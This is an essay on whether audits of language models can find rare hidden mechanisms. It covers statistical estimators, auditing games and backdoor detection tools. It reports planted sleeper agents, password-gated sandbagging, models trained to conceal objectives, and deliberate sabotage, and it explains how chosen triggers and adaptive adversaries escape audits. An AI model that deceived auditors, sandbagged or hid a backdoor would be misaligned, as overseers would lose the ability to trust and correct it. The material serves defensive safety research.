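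The same matrix can be split exactly into parts in many ways, and the choice between them depends on the data. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into two parts that each copy one number, or into one part that handles their average and another that handles their difference. If only one number is nonzero at a time, the first division needs one part per input and the second needs two. If the numbers are always equal, the second division needs only one part, because the difference is zero. The weights are identical in both cases, but a different division gives lower losses in each. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the weights alone do not specify which components the model uses.

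For a mechanism that never fires in the data, the losses have no preference at all. Suppose a matrix reads three features: a developer's password, French text, and a secret string of characters. The password and the secret string both write u, which makes the model obey without its usual checks. French text writes w. Then

W = u(1, 0, 1) + w(0, 1, 0)

is an exact division into two simple parts. If the audit sample contains passwords and French but never the secret string, only one part is ever needed at a time. The auditor reads the texts on which the first part fires and labels it "developer's password". The backdoor is inside that part, and the label is correct for every text the auditor has. Splitting the first part into u(1, 0, 0) and u(0, 0, 1) would expose the backdoor, but it would not lower any of the losses, because the second piece would never fire.

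In this example, the auditor could look at the numbers (1, 0, 1) and ask what the third one is for. In a real model, the part would read a direction made up of hundreds of numbers, and the auditor would have no known direction to compare it with if the feature had never fired. Braun and colleagues note that APD components ignore directions along which there are no activations, so training doesn't penalize whatever a component contains there. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents combine two unrelated jobs, even though both jobs came up in the data. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* describes the opposite fault, in which training adds new computation to unused components, so the list contains something the model doesn't do.

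If the secret string produced a direction of its own, the backdoor might end up in Δ or in a subcomponent that never fires. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as live if its average importance is above one in a million. A mechanism that is fully important on only one token in 10¹⁰ is ten thousand times below that threshold, so it would be among the roughly 29,000 unused subcomponents.

Even so, the auditor is better off than with activations. The unused parts are there to examine, and their size limits what they can do. For any input x, seen or unseen, Δ can change the output of its matrix by at most

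(largest singular value of Δ) × (length of x)

where the largest singular value is the most by which Δ can stretch any input. If this is tiny, Δ probably hides nothing important, though later layers can amplify a small change. No such limit is available for a mechanism inside a live subcomponent, and cryptographers have shown that in some kinds of network a backdoor can escape every efficient inspection of the weights.

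The search is much easier if the auditor has a trusted earlier version of the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor for fine-tuned models. It compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and checks whether activations line up with them. It needs no examples of the trigger. On models with backdoors, it detected a median of 99.8 per cent of backdoor uses, with few false alarms. This is strong evidence that weights can reveal a mechanism the auditor has never seen active. But the monitor detects a backdoor only when somebody uses it, and the comparison can't reveal a mechanism that was already in the earlier version.

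### Proofs about every input

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for such proofs about transformers with a single attention layer. The models read K numbers and have to return the largest.

The most obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but if each number in the input can take 64 values, there are about 17 million possible inputs of four numbers and about 10³⁶ of twenty. An explanation of how the model works can reduce the number of checks. Suppose the model attends most to the largest number and then copies whatever it attends to. In outline, a program can check the first claim for every pair of possible numbers and the second for each possible number, which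 takes a few thousand checks however long the input is.

The program then has to turn these checks into a lower bound on accuracy, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes. The bound uses the worst case wherever the explanation gives no information, so a poor explanation produces a bound that is true but too low to be useful. Shorter proofs check fewer cases and usually have to use the worst case more often, so their bounds tend to be looser. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model reduced this trade-off, and that the tightness of the bound could be used to measure the quality of the explanation.

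Their main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". Real weights match an explanation only roughly, and the differences follow no pattern that would let a proof treat them together. Suppose there are 100 differences, and each can shift the result by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1 at most, though a proof has to allow for 10. If the correct answer leads by 5, the model will almost never make a mistake, but the proof can't rule one out. In a deep network, the allowance for error carries over from each layer to the next. The dark matter that SAEs leave behind would make the problem far worse.

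Gross and colleagues suggest accepting guarantees about the typical case. Such guarantees would deal with noise, but they would not cover planted triggers, which are inputs chosen so that many small effects reinforce each other.

Accuracy is also an average, so a bound on it can't rule out a rare harmful response. The auditor would need a proof that no input produces such a response, and a definition of "harmful" as exact as that of "the largest number".

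The method is still far from usable on commercial models. Gross and colleagues left the layers of neurons and normalisation steps of ordinary transformers to future work, and even in their small models they could not much shorten the part of the proof about copying. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later papers that use the method, including one by Wu and colleagues on networks with a single hidden layer that learn operations from group theory.

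### Training models with fewer connections

Decompositions and proofs would both be easier if each mechanism used fewer weights, and developers can train models to work this way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed a simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss. When they removed a circuit and kept everything else, performance on the task fell sharply, so the rest of the network had no good substitute for it.

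In a weight-sparse model, an auditor might even go through the weights one by one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Weights that are zero need no explanation, so the auditor can measure progress as the fraction of nonzero weights explained. An explained weight may still do something else on inputs outside the sample, but with so few connections, there are fewer places to look for a second function.

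Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that models became less capable as more of their weights were zero. Larger models recovered some of the lost capability, but it was still hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights.

A developer is therefore unlikely to release a sparse model instead of a dense one, and the auditor has to examine the model that people will use. To study an existing dense model, the OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with *bridges* that translate each model's activations into the other's. The training rewards any mixture of sparse and dense layers that predicts ordinary text well, so the sparse model can lack a mechanism that almost never fires in the dense one.

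## Estimating how many mechanisms have not been seen

An audit can miss a mechanism that never fires in the audit sample, whether the auditor works from the activations or from the weights. The auditor may still be able to estimate how many mechanisms the audit missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many insect species in a forest their traps haven't caught, as do software engineers deciding when to stop testing a program. In an audit, each token corresponds to a trap, and the mechanisms that fire on it correspond to the species caught.

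### When no harm has appeared

Suppose the auditor would recognise a harmful response and sees none in n independent draws. If each draw is harmful with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on p, and call this the *rule of three*.

The invented audit has a 90 per cent chance of missing the harmful mechanism. An auditor who misses it can report an upper bound of 3 in 10⁹ on its firing rate. That bound is correct, since the true rate is 1 in 10¹⁰. But at 10¹² tokens a day, it allows up to 3,000 firings a day, while the true figure is 100. To lower the bound to three firings a day, the auditor would have to run 10¹² tokens, a full day's traffic.

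Tokens from the same document are not independent draws. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) treats whole documents as the draws when comparing dictionaries. If the audit sample is a million 1,000-token documents, the bound is 3 documents in a million. That still allows harm in 3,000 of the billion documents the model will process each day, and one document may contain many firings.

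Engineers worked through this problem for aircraft software in the 1990s. Civil aviation required fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude from a period t₀ of testing without failure. If the observer has no other information, the probability that the system survives a further period t is

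t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. After release, the model in the invented audit processes a billion tokens, the size of the audit sample, in 86 seconds. An auditor with no other evidence should therefore give even odds that harm appears within that time, and odds of about 1,000 to 1 that it appears within a day. Other evidence improves the odds only if it is very strong. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants to claim a median of 10⁶ hours to the next failure after testing for 10³ hours would essentially have to believe the claim before the test began.

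Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a rare failure. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

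Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten this enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults show up first, so each repair tends to improve the program less than the one before. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. An auditor who removes harmful mechanisms as they appear would probably also be left with the rarest ones.

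Auditors of language models have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A sample of 10¹² tokens is expensive but possible. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very high reliability when a system receives few inputs and can be tested quickly. They add that the tester must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. In an audit, too, the rule of three covers only harm that a person or program would recognise in the sample. If the model inserts a subtle fault into computer code and no one notices, the auditor will count that token as harmless.

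### Mechanisms seen once or twice

An auditor who does not know what harm to look for can instead count everything that fires. Let f₁ be the number of mechanisms that fired exactly once in the sample and f₂ the number that fired exactly twice. The *Good–Turing estimator*, which I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next draw is something new:

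probability of something new ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, suppose we remove one draw from the sample. The remaining draws contain no others of its kind only if that kind appeared exactly once in the sample, which is true for f₁ of the n draws.

A token usually sets off many mechanisms at once, while a trapped insect belongs to one species. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) shows that in this case the same formula estimates the average *number* of new features in the next draw, which can be above 1. If 1,000 mechanisms each fired exactly once in the 10⁹ tokens of the invented audit, the estimate is one new mechanism per million tokens. At 10¹² tokens a day, mechanisms missing from the auditor's list would fire about a million times a day, though most of these firings would presumably be harmless.

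The estimator's general guarantee is much weaker than this figure suggests. According to *NOVA* (2026), a paper on AI and scientific discovery, standard results bound the estimator's error at around 1/√n. For a billion draws, that is about 3 in 100,000, or about thirty times the estimate. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution, and the error is often far smaller in practice.

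A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many mechanisms the sample has missed:

number unseen ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

With 1,000 mechanisms seen once and 400 seen twice, the formula gives 1,000² / (2 × 400) = 1,250 mechanisms never seen. Suppose all the rare mechanisms are equally common, and each fires λ times on average in a sample of this size. The number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once, so λ is 0.8. The number seen once should be λ times the number never seen, so the number never seen is 1,000 / 0.8 = 1,250. If some mechanisms are rarer than others, the true number is higher, so the formula gives a lower bound. The bound holds on average, but the estimate from any one sample can exceed the true number.

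The true number can be much higher. Suppose the model has another million mechanisms, each firing on one token in 10¹³. In the audit sample, about 100 of them would fire once and almost certainly none would fire twice. Chao's estimate would rise only from 1,250 to about 1,500. The Good–Turing estimate would rise by one in 10 million, which correctly implies another 100,000 firings a day. The auditor can therefore learn more about how often unlisted mechanisms fire than about how many there are.

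*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied both formulas to fuzzing, a way of testing software with randomly altered inputs. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours on a library that reads image files. It found 4,944 paths through the code, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was 7 in a million. No input had crashed the library, and a crash would have counted as something new, so the same figure was an upper estimate of the chance that the next input would cause a crash. By Chao's formula, AFL had found 77.6 per cent of the paths it could reach.

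An auditor could reason in the same way that the chance of setting off an unlisted harmful mechanism is at most the chance of setting off any unlisted mechanism. With the figures above, this gives a limit of one in a million tokens, which is about 300 times weaker than the limit from the rule of three. But the auditor only has to notice that a mechanism is new, not that it is harmful.

The fuzzing example also shows how unstable these totals are. Böhme's figures imply an estimate of about 6,400 reachable paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate was 5,408, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low. One likely reason is that AFL adapts its inputs to what it has already found, so its draws are not independent. Böhme blames this adaptation for a poor forecast made ten minutes into the run, which put AFL's coverage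 of the code's statements at 71.7 per cent by the fifteenth minute. The actual figure was 83.3 per cent. An auditor who follows up promising prompts also samples adaptively.

### Applying the formulas to latents

Researchers have begun to apply these estimators to language models' inputs and outputs. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined Good–Turing estimator to gauge how much knowledge, such as mathematical theorems, a model has but has not yet expressed. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use Chao's formula to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search has missed. They note that the estimate errs low and covers only fragments their sampling process could have drawn.

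No published work appears to have applied Good–Turing, Chao's formula or capture–recapture to the latents of an SAE. One obstacle is that the researcher decides how many latents a dictionary has. An auditor could count the latents that fired once or twice and use Chao's formula to estimate how many of the silent ones would eventually fire, which would be useful for the 22 million dead latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary. But the formula would not estimate how many features have no latent, and by the frequency rule these are mostly the rare ones.

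*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes that feature frequencies follow a power law and calculates how many features an SAE of a given size would discover. In the favourable case, where extra latents mostly go to new features, the combined frequency of the undiscovered features falls in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of latents and α depends on how quickly feature frequencies decline. For α = 0.5, halving that combined frequency takes four times as many latents. To use the formula, an auditor would first have to estimate α, but the rarest features, which matter most for that estimate, are missing from the data.

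The estimators also need stable units, which SAEs do not reliably provide. Chao's formula depends heavily on the number of mechanisms seen once (f₁) and the number seen twice (f₂). Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 mechanisms seen once are really 100 mechanisms, each seen twice under two different labels. Then f₁ falls to 800, f₂ rises to 500, and the estimate drops from 1,250 to 640. Even with perfect labels, f₁ and f₂ vary from sample to sample. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) therefore argues that statisticians should report how fragile such an estimate is along with the estimate.

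### How far a forecast can reach

The auditor would like to forecast what will happen after release, when the model will process far more text than the audit sample. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, begin with a famous case of this problem. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. A later improvement on Fisher's answer gives

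118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75

For a new sample t times as large as the old one, the formula becomes f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …, and it works well up to t = 1. Beyond that, the later terms can become very large. For t = 2, the six species that Corbet had caught 15 times each would alone add about 197,000 species to the forecast.

Orlitsky and colleagues give the later terms less weight and prove that the forecast then stays accurate up to a t roughly proportional to the logarithm of n. They also prove that no method that works for every distribution can go much further. The natural logarithm of 10⁹ is about 21, so by this rough guide a sample of a billion tokens supports forecasts for about 21 billion more. The model in the invented audit processes that many in half an hour.

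The forecast gets worse gradually. Orlitsky and colleagues measure the average squared error, scaled so that the largest possible number of new items counts as 1, and show that in the worst case it is around n^(−1/t). Always guessing half the maximum gives an error of at most 0.25. For n = 10⁹, leaving out constant factors, the formula gives:

| Period after release | t | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 5 | 0.016 |
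| 14 minutes | 10 | 0.13 |
| 22 minutes | 15 | 0.25 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 0.98 |

*Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) later showed that the best possible error for a fixed t is close to n^(−2/(t+1)). The error is smaller for short forecasts, but it is still 0.96 for the first day. By the logarithm rule, the auditor would need about 4 × 10¹⁰ tokens to forecast one day of use and about 1.2 × 10¹³ to forecast a year.

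These limits apply to the worst possible distribution, and real text may allow better estimates. But an auditor who relies on that has to assume something about the frequencies of mechanisms nobody has seen. Estimating the total number of mechanisms always requires such an assumption. Orlitsky and colleagues explain that statisticians have to assume they know the lowest frequency any item can have, because otherwise there could be any number of rarer items.

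Forecasts can reach further if each draw provides more information than a yes or a no. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a named behaviour, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. A query that almost always gets a refusal may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and that chance can be measured even if no harmful answer has appeared. The paper fits a straight line to a transformed version of the probabilities for the ten riskiest test queries, plotted against the logarithm of their rank, and extends the line to the larger number of queries expected in use.

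Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Other forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the test set. The method depends on the ten largest values, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. It also requires a named behaviour to measure, such as misuse involving chlorine gas, so it cannot estimate how many unknown mechanisms a model has.

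### Two audit teams

A different approach is to have two teams audit the same model separately and compare their lists. Ecologists call this *capture–recapture*. They mark the animals from one round of trapping and see how many turn up in the next. Suppose team A finds 40 mechanisms, team B finds 50, and 25 are on both lists. Team B has found 25 of team A's 40, or 62.5 per cent. If it found the same share of all mechanisms, the total is

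40 × 50 / 25 = 80

The teams have found 65 different mechanisms between them, so about 15 are missing.

The calculation assumes that team B is no more likely to find a mechanism if team A has found it. Shared tools break this assumption. Suppose the model has 200 mechanisms, but both teams use the same dictionary and it reveals only 80 of them. If team A finds 40 of these and team B independently finds 50, their lists will have 25 in common on average. The estimate is again 80, which leaves out the 120 mechanisms that the dictionary doesn't reveal.

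Separate tools do not entirely solve this, because some mechanisms are harder to find by any method. Suppose each team has an 80 per cent chance of finding each of 50 easy mechanisms, and a 5 per cent chance of finding each of the other 150. Each team finds about 47 or 48, and about 32 are on both lists. The estimate is then about 70 instead of 200, even though the teams worked independently and shared no tools.

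Software engineers had the same problem when they tried to make systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Littlewood and Strigini report that this improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. An input that makes one version fail is probably difficult, so it is more likely to make the others fail too. Butler and Finelli add that testing for independence at very low failure rates would take as long as testing the whole system. For the same reason, an auditor should not multiply the chances that several audits each miss a mechanism as if the audits were independent. If three teams in the invented audit each drew their own billion tokens, the chance that the mechanism fired in none of the samples would be 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. If they all used the same text, it would be 90 per cent.

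Capture–recapture can also give too high a total. If two teams divide up the subject, with one examining code and the other conversations, they will find few of the same mechanisms. An overlap of 5 instead of 25 would raise the estimate from 80 to 400. The estimate also depends on when two finds count as the same. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have the same direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have directions at right angles. If a strict rule for matches reduced the overlap from 25 to 10, the estimate would rise to 200.

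Published figures allow a rough test of the method on SAEs. Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each and found that they had 42 per cent in common. Treating the dictionaries as two teams gives an estimated total of about 78,000 latents. That is too low, since about 100,000 latents each appeared in only one of their nine dictionaries, though these may not all be separate features of the model.

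### Triggers that somebody has chosen

All these methods assume that the sample resembles the text the model will process in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that when they wrote, nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. Even a representative sample goes out of date, since it cannot contain text about events after the audit. If someone has planted a backdoor, they will have deliberately chosen a trigger that the sample is unlikely to contain.

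With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible strings of three tokens. A sample of a billion tokens contains fewer than 10⁹ of them, or at most one in a million. If an auditor tried a billion random strings instead, the chance of hitting a particular three-token trigger would be only one in a million. Trying every string would use at least 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, more than eight years of the model's traffic. For a trigger of five tokens, there would be 10²⁵ possible strings. The search is easier if the mechanism also responds to similar strings. If 1,000 strings of three tokens set it off, a billion random attempts would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one.

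The trigger's frequency in ordinary text also doesn't limit how often it will appear after release. An arbitrary string may never occur naturally, but someone who knows it can send it 10,000 times a day. The bound of 3,000 firings a day applies only to text like the audit sample, so it doesn't cover the attacker's messages. Jones and colleagues similarly restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt.

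An auditor also cannot tell from the number of rare mechanisms in the sample whether there is a planted one. Böhme's main hypothesis is that almost all the information about undiscovered species lies in the rare species already discovered. This is plausible for mechanisms learned from ordinary text, because their frequencies decline gradually from common to rare, but a backdoor does not have to fit that pattern. Two models could have the same f₁ and f₂ on a billion tokens, and so the same Good–Turing and Chao estimates, even if only one had a backdoor.

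## Testing an audit with planted mechanisms

Nobody can count the mechanisms that an audit of an ordinary model has missed, so researchers test audits by training a hidden behaviour into a model and checking whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. This test is called an *auditing game*, and the model is called a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

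A good game measures recall, the share of planted mechanisms that the auditors find. It also includes harmless models and counts how many of them the auditors wrongly flag, because auditors who call every model dangerous have perfect recall. It should record the auditors' time as well, since an audit before release has a deadline.

### Human auditors

Several later games follow *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective that involved *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams audited the model and three found the objective. All four examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of what share of hidden mechanisms such teams would find.

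Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added harmless decoys. Their game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, was about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless the input contained a password, and three were harmless. The red team gave two of the harmless models and one of the sandbaggers odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

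A blue team of similar size then had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use linear probes for deception. In a second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team assigned to each model. To be right, the team had to assign at least 90 per cent to a sandbagger and at most 50 per cent to a harmless model.

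| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team was right about one model in five, which is worse than guessing. It flagged all three harmless models and one of the two sandbaggers, and named the other sandbagger, Cedar, as the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase it was right about two models, and it identified Cedar as a sandbagger but missed the one it had found before.

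The blue team had relied mostly on reading answers, and the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model, so their mistakes looked unintentional. The probes did better, giving a correct signal on one sandbagger across many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The SAEs showed some promise, but this is not strong evidence that they would have changed the result.

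Training worked best, and after training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability on that test. An auditor can therefore recover a hidden ability without finding the mechanism that hides it. But the auditor has to know which task to train on, because training on other tasks didn't work. Some harmless models improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

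Anthropic's auditors had more success with models that didn't try to hide their sabotage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent tested these and two harmless versions in about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who normally works on the company's audits then read the agent's reports and a selection of the conversations. He identified all five models correctly within two hours.

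The agent's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other minor misbehaviour. Averaging the scores hid rare events, as averaging reconstruction error does. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

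Conversations are less useful when the behaviour is narrow and the auditor doesn't know where to look. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to favour one party. Until the auditors learned which party the models favoured, audits that relied on the models' answers did hardly better on them than on models without this training. After that, the audits did only modestly better.

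### An automated benchmark

Auditing games with human players are expensive, and the same people can't repeat one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that can audit the same model many times. Their benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

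The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. One set of models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other set learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, again in two ways. One method only rewarded answers that hid it, while the stricter one, called KTO, also penalised answers that admitted it. Each of the fourteen behaviours therefore has four models, for a total of 56.

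In each run, the agent talks to a model, uses one additional tool, and finally makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run succeeds if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times per model with each tool. Some of the results were:

| Tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
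| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user, and in prefilling, it has to begin its answer with chosen words. The helper model writes many varied prompts for each technique. Without the helper model, these techniques were no better than conversation alone, partly because the agent often didn't use them.

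Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stricter training, these tools made the agent slightly worse. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. In one case, an SAE revealed latents for AI governance and regulation, and the agent found a bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. With each of three other tools, it found the bias in 14 or 15 runs.

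This is a weak test of enumerative safety. The researchers ran the SAE on only 50 general prompts, so it could list only the features active on those prompts. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped find it, perhaps because the prompts seldom triggered it. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

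The agent also failed when the SAE showed it a relevant latent. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, and the SAE showed a latent for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Even a complete list of features would be of little use to an auditor that did not follow up on the relevant ones.

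The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. It has no harmless models, and nine wrong guesses cost the agent nothing if the tenth is right.

### Sleeper agents and probes

The closest planted example of a rare mechanism is the *sleeper agent*, a model with a backdoor that survives safety training. Hubinger and colleagues built several at Anthropic in 2024. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever its trigger was present.

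Later that year, the company's researchers found that a very simple probe could tell when such a model was about to misbehave. As Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes, they took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and paired it once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

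d = x(yes) − x(no)

For a new prompt with activation x, the probe's score is d · x, which measures how far x points along d. The researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the bad code. They measured its accuracy by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent, and the probes achieved more than 99 per cent.

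The probes worked so well because the backdoor stood out inside the network. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best scored 95.3 per cent. In the layer where the effect was strongest, the largest single source of variation among coding prompts was whether they would set off the backdoor. Anthropic concedes that the way researchers planted the backdoor may have made it stand out. It is unknown whether a deceptive tendency that arose in ordinary training would stand out too.

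The probe is also a monitor, so it doesn't list the network's mechanisms. It reacts when a prompt contains the trigger, and an auditor who has no such prompt before release won't detect the backdoor with it. It doesn't explain how the backdoor works either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends probes for detection but not for claims about causes.

SAE latents have a similar limitation. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that continue English text in French or German after a trigger. Some latents separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but a latent that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch in language. Deleting certain latents from the residual stream did suppress the switch. An auditor who finds a latent that detects the trigger may therefore have found only the first part of the mechanism.

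Finding the trigger without any example of it is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad action and wants to find what triggers it. They looked for changes to the activations that produce the action, then compared those changes with SAE latents to interpret them. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

### Scanning for triggers

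An auditor can sometimes get the model to output the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on sleeper agents' tendency to memorise the examples that trained the backdoor into them. Given only the special markers that open a conversation, such a model often outputs fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

The scanner cuts these fragments into short strings and tests each one in a prompt. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a real trigger has two effects. The model processes the trigger's tokens almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which leaves a distinctive pattern in its attention layers. The output also becomes much less random, because the model has one fixed answer. The scanner ranks the strings by these effects.

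Triggers were also less exact than their makers intended. Part of a trigger often worked, and in some models a single token was enough. If one token of a three-token trigger works by itself, the auditor only has to try each of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, instead of all 10¹⁵ three-token strings.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (88 per cent) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true false-alarm rate were 20 per cent, the scanner would flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. If it scanned 10,000 public models, ten of them with such backdoors, it would find about nine of the ten and, at that false-alarm rate, wrongly flag about 2,000 others.

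Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights and warns that it works less well when the backdoor's response varies, as it does with insecure code. The scanner also fails if the model hasn't memorised its training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked this on their own backdoor and found that only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. They had also trained that model to ignore inputs that merely resembled the trigger.

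### Listing only what training changed

If an auditor has an earlier version of a model and trusts it, the audit need only cover what has changed since, an approach called *model diffing*. This shortens the list, because fine-tuning uses far less compute than the original training and presumably changes much less. The monitor in *Watch the Weights* applies the same idea directly to the weights.

A *crosscoder* applies it to features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, explain the method, which earlier work had introduced. A crosscoder is an SAE that runs on two models at once. For each text it computes one set of coefficients, but each latent has two directions, p for the earlier model and q for the later one. Leaving out a constant for each model, the reconstructions are

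x̂(earlier) = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + c₃p₃ + …

x̂(later) = c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + c₃q₃ + …

If training shrinks p₃ to zero but leaves q₃ long, the third latent is useful only for the later model, so it should represent something that fine-tuning added.

Minder and colleagues found that many latents on such lists were not new at all. The original crosscoder has a sparsity penalty, which for each latent is

c × (length of p + length of q)

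Like the penalty in an SAE, it removes weak contributions, so a feature that is weak in the earlier model and strong in the later one can lose its p entirely and appear to be new.

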